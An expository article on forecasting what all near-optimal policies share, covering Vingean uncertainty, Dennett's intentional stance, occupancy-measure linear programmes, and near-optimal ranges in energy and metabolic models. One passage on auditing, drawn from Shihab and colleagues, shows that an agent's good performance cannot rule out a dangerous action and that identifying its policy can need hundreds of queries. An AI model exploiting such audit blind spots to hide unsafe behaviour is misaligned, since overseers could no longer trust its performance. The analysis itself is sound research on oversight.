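# Predicting what near-optimal policies have in common

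## Why results can be easier to predict than actions

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to further a goal, such as a person, a chess program, or perhaps a company. Forecasting an agent usually means forecasting its next action. That may be the hardest thing to predict about a very capable agent, and an observer can often do better by asking what all the good ways of reaching the goal have in common. Philosophers of mind were discussing such forecasts by the early 1980s. Writers on AI took them up later because they expected machines whose individual choices no person could foresee.

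Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, gives the usual illustration in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagines visiting a distant city where a local friend offers to drive him to the airport. He does not know the streets, so he cannot predict which way the friend will go at each intersection, let alone the whole sequence of turns. Yet he is confident enough that they will reach the airport to get into the car with a flight leaving soon. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived across town and every turn were different.

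To predict that he will make his flight, the passenger must know that his friend wants him to make it, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. He doesn't need to know which streets the friend will take, and what he knows doesn't let him predict them. Ordinary forecasting methods can predict the intermediate states as well as the final one. An astronomer who runs a model of the planets forward step by step computes their positions along the way. Even a formula that skips the steps can be used for any of them. For example, a formula for which face a coin shows after being turned over a hundred times gives the face after fifty turns just as easily.

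### The terms, applied to the drive

A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent does in every situation. The friend's policy includes today's route and also what he would do if he found a bridge closed. The *value* of a policy is the total reward or utility the agent can expect from it, judged by the agent's own standards. Suppose the friend loses one point for each minute of driving and 500 points if the passenger misses the flight.

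| Policy | Value | Uses the tunnel | Passenger makes the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside road | −30 | yes | yes |
| Ring road | −31 | yes | yes |
| Old town | −32 | yes | yes |
| Coast road | −50 | no | yes |
| Stay at home | −500 | no | no |

A policy counts as near-optimal if its value is within a *tolerance*, written ε, of the best achievable value. The *near-optimal set* contains all such policies for a given goal and environment. With ε = 2, it contains the first three. A *feature* is any property of the behaviour or its results that one can state without listing the exact actions, such as "uses the tunnel" or "reaches the airport in time". A *shared feature* is one that every policy in the near-optimal set has, or has to nearly the same degree.

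At ε = 2, the tunnel and the arrival are both shared features, but the choice of road is not. At ε = 20, the coast road also counts as near-optimal, so the tunnel is no longer shared. The arrival remains shared until ε reaches 470, when staying at home becomes near-optimal. The forecast "he will get me there" is therefore a claim about how badly the friend would have to do, by his own standards, before the forecast failed. The formal test for a shared feature builds on the same comparison between the best policy and the best policy that lacks the feature.

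### Two reasons why actions are hard to predict

One reason actions can be harder to predict is that the predictor cannot work out which one is best. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write a story about a person with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates the problem with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers were not that good at chess, so in building it they gave up the ability to foresee its moves.

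The principle applies only in domains too complicated for perfect play, which excludes tic-tac-toe because people can explore the whole game. It also requires a predictor who works without machine aid. A reader of the entry objected that a person could carry out Deep Blue's computations on paper. That is possible in principle, but the person would be running the program so slowly that the game would end long before they had a prediction. The principle therefore still describes a limit on predictors who have much less computation available than the agent does.

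The other reason is that a person may not care which of two nearly equal options he takes. With a perfect map and live traffic data, the passenger may know that the riverside road takes 30 minutes and the ring road 31. He still cannot say which one his friend will take if the friend does not care about a minute. This would be true even if the two were equally skilled drivers.

Either difficulty can occur alone. For example, a chess position may have only one winning move, so the goal of winning completely determines the choice, but finding that move may require looking further ahead than a weak player can.

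Shared features deal most directly with the case of several good options. A predictor who can work out the near-optimal set can read off what its members have in common. Otherwise, the predictor needs an argument that covers the whole set without listing its members, and such arguments are not always available. The passenger has one for the arrival, since no policy that leaves him at home does well at this job. He has no such argument for the tunnel because he does not know it exists, even though at ε = 2 it is as much a shared feature as the arrival.

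### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names the passenger's state of mind when the agent is smarter than the observer: the observer is less confident about the agent's exact actions and more confident about the outcome. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky admits that he could not tell Kasparov's play from that of a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", and would guess the same move for either man in any position, the best move he could see himself. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only the probability he gives to Kasparov winning. A win for Kasparov covers a vast and vague class of final positions, but a draw or a win for Mr. G would count against the belief, so it is more than ignorance.

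Arbital illustrates this with a thought experiment. An observer plays chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves she writes down a probability for every legal move. She can be well calibrated, meaning that events she calls 5% likely happen 5% of the time, without being good at predicting moves. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, for example, she can give each of them 5%. She then plays RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities she would have given Deep Blue's moves in that position. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both opponents, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

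A toy game shows how both expectations can be right. Suppose the machine must move ten times, with two options each time, and only one option keeps its winning position. The observer can't tell which, so she assigns 50% to each option at every step. RandomBlue keeps the winning position through all ten moves with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Deep Blue, if it is as strong as she thinks, nearly always does so. She believes Deep Blue will pick the winning option all ten times, whichever option that is, but she can't express this belief by assigning 50% to each option.

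An observer who could compute all the consequences of each move would see which one wins and put 100% on it. A RandomBlue drawing from her probabilities would then play exactly like Deep Blue and get the same results. In chess, the whole position is visible, so the gap between the two forecasts can only come from limited computation. A real observer lacks what Arbital calls logical omniscience, the ability to know everything that follows from what one already knows.

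The drive to the airport is a bit different from chess because the passenger lacks a map. Even a perfect reasoner without a map would be just as unsure of the turns and just as sure of the arrival. A commenter on an earlier version of the thought experiment, in Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), suggested treating the whole phenomenon as asymmetric information, where one party knows things that the other does not. That seems right for the drive, but it fits chess only if "information" includes the results of calculations that anyone could in principle have done.

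The contrast is clearest when a move surprises the observer. Suppose she expected Deep Blue to play x, but it plays z, which she thought unlikely. Deep Blue plays the move it estimates has the highest chance of winning, so it rated z above x and every other move. The most likely explanation is that z is much stronger than she thought. Move x may also be worse than she thought, but that alone wouldn't explain why z beat all the others. She should now expect a worse result than she did before. If RandomBlue plays z, it chose the move at random, so she has no reason to revise her low rating of z and should expect to win sooner.

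Arbital sets exact ties aside here because a deep search with finely graded scores hardly ever produces one, but near-ties still matter. If the observer knows that x and z are about equally good, she learns almost nothing about either player from seeing z. When the friend makes an odd turn, he may know a shortcut, or he may not have minded which way he went. A surprising move is evidence of hidden quality only if the observer had failed to see the best move, and it becomes weaker evidence as the number of good options grows.

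Readers objected to the calibration in the 2008 version, where the random player draws its moves from Yudkowsky's guesses about Kasparov. Yudkowsky had remarked that this player would sometimes open with a dreadful pawn move that Kasparov would never make. The readers replied that if he is sure of that, he should give the move zero probability, and then the random player will never make it either. They are right about that opening, but the random player is still likely to blunder later in the game. A 2% chance of a blunder on each move gives about a 55% chance of at least one in forty moves. The observer may also be right to assign that 2%, because Kasparov does occasionally play moves that look terrible, but he plays them in positions where they work.

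A blunter objection in the comments on *Belief in Intelligence* is that everyone can predict a pinball will end in the hole without being able to trace its path, though no intelligence guides it. The best answer in that discussion uses the same test as RandomBlue. The odds of every bounce are enough to work out that the ball reaches the bottom, whereas an observer's odds for each of Kasparov's moves will give the wrong result for the game unless the observer adds that he is trying to win. Another commenter compared the driver to a thermostat. We can't say when it will switch the heating on, but we can predict the room's temperature because the thermostat controls the heating to maintain it. This explanation removes the apparent paradox in the airport story. It also means that the forecast is only as good as the grounds for thinking that the agent can steer toward an outcome, and that it is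 steering toward the one we expect.

### Dennett's stance and Yampolskiy's proof

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a method of prediction he called the intentional stance. One treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs it ought to have given its situation and what desires it ought to have given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. In a typical chess position, this narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones, but does not identify which will be played. Similarly, it may let us predict with high confidence that a stock trader will not buy utility stocks today, even though it cannot predict her exact trades.

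Dennett counted this neutrality about detail as a strength. He imagines Martians who know physics well enough to compute every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. They miss a real pattern if they fail to see that countless other movements, even another person's, would have had the same effect on the market. In another example, a Martian and an Earthling hear Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts at once that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating everything that happens along the way, including the braking at an intersection that prevents a collision.

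He required the stance to yield predictions that one did not already have, which rules out a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is. He also acknowledged that the stance sometimes fails, because nobody is perfectly rational. His rule is to attribute the desires the system ought to have, which for people include survival, food and comfort. This is easy with Mrs. Gardner's husband, but with an unfamiliar machine it is the step most likely to go wrong.

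The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the pessimistic case in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even when we know its final goals. His proof, which he repeats in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

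This restates Vinge's principle and has the same limits. It rules out an unaided person predicting every decision correctly, but not predicting most of them or using another machine to help. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, by which no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. That would count against forecasting outcomes as much as actions, but the theorem only concerns procedures that must work on all programs. A forecaster usually considers one agent and has some reason to think it competent.

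He accepts that it is still possible to make better-than-random forecasts and to predict overall outcomes. But he denies that a known outcome makes a system safe, because many paths lead to any desirable state and he thinks most of them are unsafe. The passenger can be certain of reaching the airport without knowing whether his friend will run red lights on the way.

### What forecasters propose to predict instead

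An observer can often predict which mistakes a capable agent will avoid. Dennett's chess computer will not take your knight, because it would then lose a rook in a later exchange. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the general version, that an efficient agent "never makes a mistake you can predict". A weak player is at little disadvantage in making these predictions, because a better player can also see any blunder she sees. But the outcome must be a mistake by the agent's own standards. A friend driving to the airport will avoid missing the flight, but may not care about scratching the car. Some safe predictions about what an agent will not do don't depend on its skill. A novice knows that a chess program will not reach out and upset the board (an example from Yudkowsky's 2015 *Cognitive uncontainability*), but the reason is that chess programs have no hands, which is also true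 of bad ones.

*Outcomes reached* include the arrival and the won game. Each outcome is a range of final states. For someone driving to the supermarket, any parking space will do. A comment under *Aiming at the Target*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, describes such a driver as aiming at a region of possible states. People dispute whether this kind of forecast works for AI systems, partly because the forecaster has to know the goal.

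A forecaster may be able to predict which resources an agent will acquire without knowing its goal. In an Arbital thought experiment, we find a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. If it contained superconducting cables, we could guess that its builders wanted to move electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. This reasoning relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means are useful for many different final goals. If the claim holds, an observer can be more confident about which resources an agent will acquire than about its final goal.

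## Testing whether a feature is shared by the whole near-optimal set

An observer can test a feature of the drive to the airport by reading down a column with five entries. Most problems have far too many policies for that. An agent with four possible actions in each of 100 situations can choose in advance what to do in all of them in 4¹⁰⁰ ways, which is more than 10⁶⁰. The observer can still work out what the near-optimal policies share if she describes each one by how often it takes each action on average.

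Because near-optimality depends on the average score, the near-optimal set can also include policies that choose at random. If the friend in the table stays at home one time in 235 and otherwise takes the riverside road, he loses 470/235 = 2 points on average, so this policy is near-optimal at ε = 2. The passenger can therefore count on reaching the airport with a probability of at least 99.6%. The friend's use of the tunnel is less certain. If he takes the coast road one time in ten, he also loses 2 points on average, so the probability that he uses the tunnel may be as low as 90%.

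### Describing a policy by its averages

The calculation is usually done in a *Markov decision process*, a model in which an agent takes an action at each step, receives a numerical reward and moves from its current state to another. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that most work on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error, makes this assumption. If earlier events also matter, the modeller has to include them in the state.

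The model also has starting probabilities μ and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as one now. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often it takes each action a in each state s, with later times discounted. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, use the standard definition:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at time t)

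The factor (1 − γ) makes the entries add up to 1. A policy's value is the sum of each entry times the reward for that state and action, so it is a weighted average of the reward per step. The total discounted reward is 1/(1 − γ) times as large, and the tolerance has to be on whichever scale the observer uses.

Not every list of numbers is the occupancy measure of a policy. An agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere, so for every state s the entries must satisfy a *flow constraint*:

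Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

The last sum is over all states s′ and actions a′ that the agent may have come from, and P is the probability that taking a′ in s′ leads to s. Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy these constraints correspond to some policy.

A small example shows how this works. An agent starts in a room and earns 1 for each step in which it chooses to stay. It can instead leave for a corridor, which pays nothing and from which it can never return. With γ = 0.9, five policies have these occupancies:

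| Policy | Staying | Leaving | In the corridor | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave at once | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Toss a coin once, then follow one of the two policies above | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.818 | 0.091 |
| Leave with probability 1/11 at every step | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

A policy that tosses a coin at every step averages the instructions "stay" and "leave", but its value is far below the average of their values, 1 and 0, because a single toss that comes up "leave" puts the agent in the corridor for good. Averaging the occupancies instead also averages the values, and we can recover a policy from the result. The averaged occupancy of the room is 0.55, of which leaving accounts for 0.05, so an agent with no memory gets the same occupancies by leaving with probability 0.05/0.55 = 1/11 at every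 step in the room.

An occupancy measure leaves out some information about a policy. An agent that tosses a coin once to decide whether to leave or stay forever has an even chance of never leaving, while an agent that leaves with probability 1/11 at every step is certain to leave eventually. Their discounted occupancies are identical, so those occupancies can't be used to tell whether an agent will ever leave. Undiscounted occupancies can be used to find the probability of leaving if the problem is sure to end, because the expected number of times a once-only event happens is its probability. Shihab and colleagues note that occupancies also contain no information about what a policy would do in states it never reaches.

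### The minimum and the maximum

The near-optimal occupancy measures are the non-negative numbers that satisfy all the flow constraints and one more inequality:

Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) ≥ V* − ε

Here r is the reward and V* is the best achievable value. Any weighted average of two occupancy measures that satisfy these conditions also satisfies them. It meets the flow constraints because they are linear, meaning they involve only sums of the entries multiplied by fixed numbers. Its value is the same weighted average of the two original values, which are both at least V* − ε, so it is also at least V* − ε. The near-optimal occupancy measures therefore form a *convex* region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. With finitely many states and actions, this region is a solid with flat sides and corners.

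A feature is linear in occupancy if it is a weighted sum of the occupancy entries, with a fixed weight for each state and action. The share of time an agent spends in the corridor is one example, with a weight of 1 in the corridor and 0 in the room. Expected fuel use is another. To test such a feature, an observer first finds V* by solving a *linear programme*, a problem of minimising or maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. She then solves two more to find the feature's minimum and maximum over the near-optimal region. For the agent with 100 situations and four actions, each programme has only 400 unknowns.

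If the minimum and maximum are close together, she can predict the feature without knowing which near-optimal policy the agent follows. If they are far apart, knowing that the agent is near-optimal isn't enough to predict it. Because the region is convex, each value in between has a near-optimal policy that produces it, so she can narrow the range only by learning something else about the agent, not by reasoning more carefully from the same premises.

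She may already know something about which kinds of policy are possible. Shihab and colleagues define the near-optimal set relative to a stated class, such as all the policies that a particular training process can produce. Such a class may not be convex, for instance if the agent cannot choose at random. The two linear programmes still give limits that no near-optimal policy in the class can exceed, but the true range may be narrower.

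The same paper shows how much harder it can be to identify the agent's policy. In one example, the environment has M branches and every policy earns the same reward. Each of M candidate policies takes an unusual action on a different branch. An auditor can choose states one at a time and ask what the agent would do in each. To name the policy correctly with probability 1 − δ, she needs at least (1 − δ)M − 1 questions, which is 899 for 1,000 candidates and 90% reliability. The minimum-and-maximum test doesn't identify the policy, but it shows, without any questions to the agent, that on any given branch an optimal agent may always take the unusual action or never take it. If that action is dangerous, the auditor then knows that the agent's good performance doesn't rule it out.

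### Three routes through a depot

Suppose a van driver can take one of three routes through a depot, worth 10, 9.9 and 9.8 to her, or a bypass worth 7. The problem ends after this one choice, so the occupancy of each route is the probability that she takes it.

To find how rarely she may visit the depot, let q be the probability that she takes the bypass. She makes up for it best by taking the route worth 10 the rest of the time, which gives her a value of

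10(1 − q) + 7q = 10 − 3q.

At ε = 0.5 this must be at least 9.5, so q can be at most 1/6, and she visits the depot with probability at least 0.833. The other ranges follow in the same way:

| Feature | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the route worth 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Takes the route worth 9.9 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Takes the route worth 9.8 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
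| Takes the bypass | 0 to 0.033 | 0 to 0.167 | 0 to 1 |
| Visits the depot | 0.967 to 1 | 0.833 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

At ε = 0.5, an observer who knows the driver's goal can't rule out any of the three routes, but she can still predict the depot fairly well. At ε = 3 she can't predict the depot either, because always taking the bypass now counts as near-optimal.

The observer would not have found the depot by looking at the routes one by one. Each of the three has a minimum of 0, but their sum has a minimum of 0.833. The driver can skip any one route because the others replace it, but she needs at least one of them. To find a shared feature like this, someone has to think of the combined quantity and test it directly.

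### Power grids and living cells

Planners of electricity systems already run this test, using cost instead of value. They use models to work out how much of each kind of plant, storage and cable to build, and how to operate it all through the year, to meet demand at the lowest cost. Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, used a model of Europe with 100 regions and a year of two-hour steps. They first found the lowest cost and set a cap at a given percentage above it. Under that cap, they minimised and maximised eight quantities in turn, such as onshore wind capacity or the amount of transmission. Repeating this for eight cost tolerances and three emission targets took 384 runs of about 6.5 hours each.

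In the model, the cheapest system with no greenhouse gas emissions costs €246 billion a year. It gets 55% of its electricity from offshore wind, 24% from onshore wind and 16% from solar panels. An extra 0.5%, about €1.2 billion a year, already lets onshore wind capacity move by some 200 gigawatts in either direction and offshore wind by 150. Total wind capacity can only move by about 100, because the two kinds of wind largely replace each other. As the tolerance grows, fewer things remain necessary:

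| Cost above the minimum | What every near-optimal system still has |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Onshore wind, offshore wind, solar, hydrogen storage, new transmission |
| 4% | Offshore wind, solar, hydrogen storage, new transmission |
| 7.5% | At least one kind of wind, solar, hydrogen storage, new transmission |
| 10% | At least one kind of wind, hydrogen storage, new transmission |

A system that may cost up to 10% more than the cheapest one still needs more than 500 gigawatts of wind turbines, two-thirds of what the cheapest one has, though these can be all onshore or all offshore. Neumann and Brown call investments that all the near-optimal systems contain *must-haves*, and those that none of them contain *must-avoids*. Batteries are neither, even when no emissions are allowed.

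Biologists run the same calculation on cell metabolism and call it flux variability analysis. Metabolism is a network of chemical reactions, and the flux of a reaction is the rate at which material passes through it. In the usual model, the cell must make and use each internal compound at the same rate, which corresponds to the flow constraints, and it grows as fast as those constraints allow. Many patterns of flux can give the same maximum growth rate. In *The effects of alternate optimal solutions in constraint-based genome-scale metabolic models* (2003), Radhakrishnan Mahadevan and Christophe Schilling held growth at its maximum and computed the smallest and largest possible flux of each reaction.

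In a simple example, a cell can absorb at most 10 units of sugar an hour and turn it into building material by either of two equally efficient pathways. At maximum growth, each pathway may carry anything from 0 to 10 units, but sugar uptake is exactly 10. If the modeller requires at least 90% of maximum growth, uptake may be anywhere from 9 to 10. A biologist can compare these ranges with measurements. A measured uptake of 6 would mean the model is wrong or the cell is growing well below its maximum.

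An observer who knows only the separate ranges still doesn't know which combinations are near-optimal. Energy researchers have often tried to find out by generating a collection of near-optimal designs and looking at what they have in common, but the next design might lack those features. Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025), in *ORACLE*, measured this risk for the capacities of six kinds of power plant in a model of the Swiss energy system. Their method tracks an inner shape, which contains only designs that are certainly near-optimal because they are averages of ones already found, and an outer shape, which contains every near-optimal design and perhaps some others. Each round enlarges the inner shape, trims the outer one, or does both. The greatest distance from the outer shape to the inner one is the largest error an analyst can still be making.

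The minimum-and-maximum runs can supply the first outer shape, a box with one range along each side. In the Swiss model, Turan and colleagues reduced the error to 1 gigawatt in 30 rounds and 0.1 gigawatts in 144, while none of five older methods reached 1 gigawatt in 200 rounds. One of those methods steers each new design away from the technologies in earlier ones. An analyst who relied on it could have concluded that a system with a lot of wind power cannot include gas or solar, although some near-optimal designs have plenty of all three. An analyst could also wrongly rule out coal plants with carbon capture, since the cheapest system has none but some near-optimal systems do.

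An analyst who claims that all the near-optimal designs share a feature therefore needs the outer shape, because the inner one can only refute the claim. Computing both used to become very slow as the rounds went on. In *G-ORACLE*, Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026) removed much of the delay by proving that the point of the outer shape farthest from the inner one can always be found at a corner, so only the corners need checking. On a European model with eight capacities, the older search for this point took more than eight hours by round 94, while theirs took at most seven seconds in each of 247 rounds.

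### Tolerance, coarseness and missing options

All these ranges depend on choices the observer makes before she computes anything, most obviously the tolerance, ε. In the depot example, the driver loses 3 by taking the bypass, so the lowest probability of a visit is 1 − ε/3 until ε reaches 3. Dividing the tolerance by the loss gives a similar limit on how often a near-optimal agent can take any costly action. The observer can get a stronger prediction by choosing a smaller ε, but it will be wrong if the agent is less careful than she assumed. Hajikazemi and Steinke cite a study by Evelina Trutnevyte in which the real history of a national electricity system diverged substantially from the cheapest path. Anyone who had forecast that system with a tolerance of 0.5% would have assumed that it minimized cost more precisely than it did.

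Energy planners state the tolerance as a percentage, which makes sense for costs because zero euros means no cost, but utilities often have no natural zero. In the depot example, 10% of the best value is 1, which gives a visit probability of at least 0.667. Adding 1,000 to the worth of every route and the bypass doesn't change the driver's preferences, but 10% of the best value is now 101, and the tolerance no longer gives any prediction. For agents in general, the tolerance should be an absolute amount, on a scale where the observer knows what a unit is worth to the agent.

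Coarser features are usually easier to predict. For example, a visit to the depot is easier to predict than a route. van Greevenbroek, Grochowicz and colleagues (2023), in *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility*, found many cases of this in a European model covering electricity, heating, transport and industry. When cost may be up to 5% above the minimum, every system that meets their conditions spends at least €34 billion a year on hydrogen infrastructure, but any one of the seven regions they studied can have none. Germany must spend at least €8.3 billion a year on wind power, but could drop either its onshore or its offshore turbines. A feature can also be too coarse to be informative. "Takes the bypass or visits the depot" has probability 1 at every tolerance, but an observer could be certain of it without knowing what the driver wanted.

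The forecast depends as much on the list of options as on the tolerance. If someone opens a second bypass worth 9.7, avoiding the depot lowers the driver's best value by only 0.3, so at ε = 0.5 she may never visit it. If the new bypass is worth 12 instead, any trip through the depot falls at least 2 short of the best value, and at ε = 0.5 the probability of a visit is at most 0.25. An observer whose map leaves out these roads will still compute 0.833 and have no warning that it is wrong. This is a serious problem with agents that may find options nobody has thought of.

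In the European model, the largest effect of this kind comes from the land available for solar power. Van Greevenbroek and colleagues kept only the designs that stayed within 5% of the least cost in all 12 scenarios, which differed in weather, technology costs and solar land. These designs needed at least €165.8 billion a year of investment in wind. When the researchers dropped the scenarios that restricted solar land most, the land available for large solar plants tripled and the minimum fell to €26.1 billion. They also required every country to produce at least 75% of the energy it uses over a year, because they considered heavy reliance on imports unlikely. They say this rule explains most of the minimum investments in individual regions.

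A planner who doesn't know which scenario will come true is right to keep only the designs that work in every scenario. But an observer predicting an agent that knows its situation, when she doesn't, has to allow for every policy that is near-optimal in at least one of the situations the agent may be in. Suppose the driver knows whether the bypass is worth 7 or 9.7 and the observer doesn't. At ε = 0.5, the driver visits the depot with probability at least 0.833 in one case and may never visit it in the other, so the observer can only guarantee a lower bound of zero. If she considered only the policies that are near-optimal in both cases, she would be overconfident.

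### All near-optimal policies, or most of them

An observer who can't find a feature that all the near-optimal policies share may look for one that most of them have. There are usually infinitely many such policies, so "most" is undefined until the observer assigns probabilities to them, which can be done in many ways. At ε = 0.5 the driver has three near-optimal options if she doesn't choose at random. If each counts once, two-thirds of them avoid the route worth 9.8. But a more detailed map might divide that route into 98 streets with the same value, and then 98 of the 100 options would use it. The driver and her goal haven't changed, and the range for that route is still 0 to 1.

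Even for the depot, the result depends on how the observer counts policies. If the driver never chooses at random, all of her near-optimal options visit it. If the observer instead spreads probability evenly over the near-optimal occupancy measures of the original four options, only about 76% of that probability falls on policies that visit the depot at least 90% of the time.

To make claims about most near-optimal designs, energy researchers usually map the near-optimal region first and then draw samples from it. *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) uses this procedure. So does *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), which studies importing fuels made with renewable electricity. Its region contains every design within 10% of the least cost, and each sample is a weighted average of designs, with weights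 chosen to spread the samples evenly. Random weights don't necessarily produce an even spread. For example, if points in a square are generated by averaging its four corners, with all sets of weights equally likely, 69% of them fall in the middle half of the square's width, compared with 50% for an even spread.

The result of sampling evenly depends on which variables are sampled. Turan and colleagues can sample evenly from the near-optimal combinations of six plant capacities, but models like theirs typically have well over 100,000 variables, including how to run each plant from hour to hour. Sampling evenly over all of those would generally give a different distribution of the six capacities. Either distribution can be useful for showing planners the variety of their options. To use either as a forecast, one would need some reason to think that the agent arrives at its policy by a process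 that resembles the sampling.

Neumann and Brown used probability differently in *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (2021). They drew 500 sets of assumptions about the future costs of wind, solar power, batteries and hydrogen storage, and repeated the minimum-and-maximum runs for each set, for a total of more than 50,000 runs. From these they calculated the share of cost sets under which a given capacity is near-optimal. With 8% extra cost allowed, any solar capacity from 100 to 1,000 gigawatts is near-optimal under about 90% of the cost sets. These percentages don't measure how common a capacity is among the near-optimal systems for any one set of costs.

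The follow-up also weakens the 2019 conclusion that hydrogen storage is a must-have. With a single set of cost assumptions, every zero-emission system within 10% of the least cost had hydrogen storage. When costs vary, a system within 8% of the least cost can do without any long-term storage under about a quarter of the assumptions, mainly those with very cheap batteries. Neumann and Brown still say some long-term storage appears essential, which seems too strong given that figure.

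When a range is too wide to be useful, the observer may do better to learn more about the goal than to guess at probabilities. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) did this for the energy supply of a German university campus in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*. They interviewed eleven people from different parts of the institution about what they wanted besides low cost, used the answers to generate 691 near-optimal alternatives, and then evaluated every alternative by each person's preferences. For a predictor, such information changes the values and therefore the near-optimal set. Suppose the van driver also dislikes the route worth 9.9, enough to lower its value by 2.9 and make it as bad as the bypass. At ε = 0.5, the most often she can take that route then falls from always to one time in six.

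## Why costly errors are ruled out and cheap variations are not

The van driver at the depot makes a single choice, so an observer can calculate an upper limit on how often she takes the bypass by dividing the tolerance by the loss from taking it. Most agents make many choices, and each one affects which choices they face later. The same division works for them because a policy's total loss in value is exactly the sum of the losses from its individual actions.

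Suppose a robot carries parcels around a warehouse and earns points for deliveries. If it drives off the edge of the loading dock, it loses 50 points, because it delivers nothing until someone repairs it. If it passes a shelf on the left instead of the right, it loses 0.01 points. Each of these numbers is a *gap*, written Δ, the value an agent loses by taking an action once and acting optimally afterwards. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025), in *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret*, define it at each step as

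Δ(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

Here V*(s) is the best value the agent can achieve from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the best it can achieve if it first takes action a. The gap is zero for the best action in any state and is never negative. A wrong turn has a small gap if the robot can quickly reverse it, but an action with permanent effects can have a large gap even if it looks harmless.

### A policy's loss is the sum of its gaps

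Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result, now known as the performance difference lemma, that compares any two policies. Let one policy act, and at each step work out how much better or worse its action is than following the other policy from the same state. The discounted sum of these differences is the difference in value between the two policies. If the policy used for comparison is optimal, each action is worse by exactly its gap, so a policy π loses

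V* − V(π) = E[Δ(s₀, a₀) + γΔ(s₁, a₁) + γ²Δ(s₂, a₂) + …]

where E is the average over the paths that π itself produces. Values are total discounted rewards in this formula. Kakade and Langford multiply theirs by 1 − γ, which rescales the gaps by the same factor and leaves the equation true.

The proof takes only a few lines. On average, an action brings a reward and leads to a state with its own best value, so the gap at step t is the average of

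V*(sₜ) − rₜ − γV*(sₜ₊₁)

Multiply this by γᵗ and add up the first three steps:

V*(s₀) − r₀ − γV*(s₁) + γV*(s₁) − γr₁ − γ²V*(s₂) + γ²V*(s₂) − γ²r₂ − γ³V*(s₃)

The terms in V*(s₁) and V*(s₂) cancel, leaving V*(s₀), minus the discounted rewards of the three steps, minus γ³V*(s₃). As the number of steps grows, the last term shrinks to zero and the discounted rewards add up to the value of π. An appendix to *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the same argument for any pair of policies.

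We can check this with the room and corridor example. If the agent earns one point for each step in the room and γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 10, and leaving forfeits all of it. An agent that leaves with probability 1/11 at every step has an expected discounted number of departures of 0.5, so it should lose 0.5 × 10 = 5. That leaves 5, half of the best value, which matches the earlier result from its occupancies.

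Discounting isn't essential. Zhang and colleagues consider an agent that is still learning a task that ends after a fixed number of steps. The agent's total loss over many attempts is called its *regret*. They show that the expected regret is the sum of every gap multiplied by the expected number of times the agent takes the corresponding action, whatever learning algorithm it uses. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) proves this finite-horizon identity for states that vary continuously.

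### Dividing the tolerance by the cost

Since no gap is negative, the actions that cost Δ or more can't account for more than the whole loss. Let N be the expected discounted number of such actions. They contribute at least NΔ to the loss, and a near-optimal policy loses at most ε, so

N ≤ ε/Δ

With γ = 0.99, an agent that took some action at every step would have a discounted count of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100. No count can be higher than that. For a tolerance of 1, the limits are:

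| Cost of the action | Limit on N | Example of what a near-optimal agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | Take it on the first step with probability 2% |
| 5 | 0.2 | Take it on the first step with probability 20% |
| 1 | 1 | Take it on the first step for certain |
| 0.1 | 10 | Take it with probability 10% at every step |
| 0.01 | 100 | Take it at every step |

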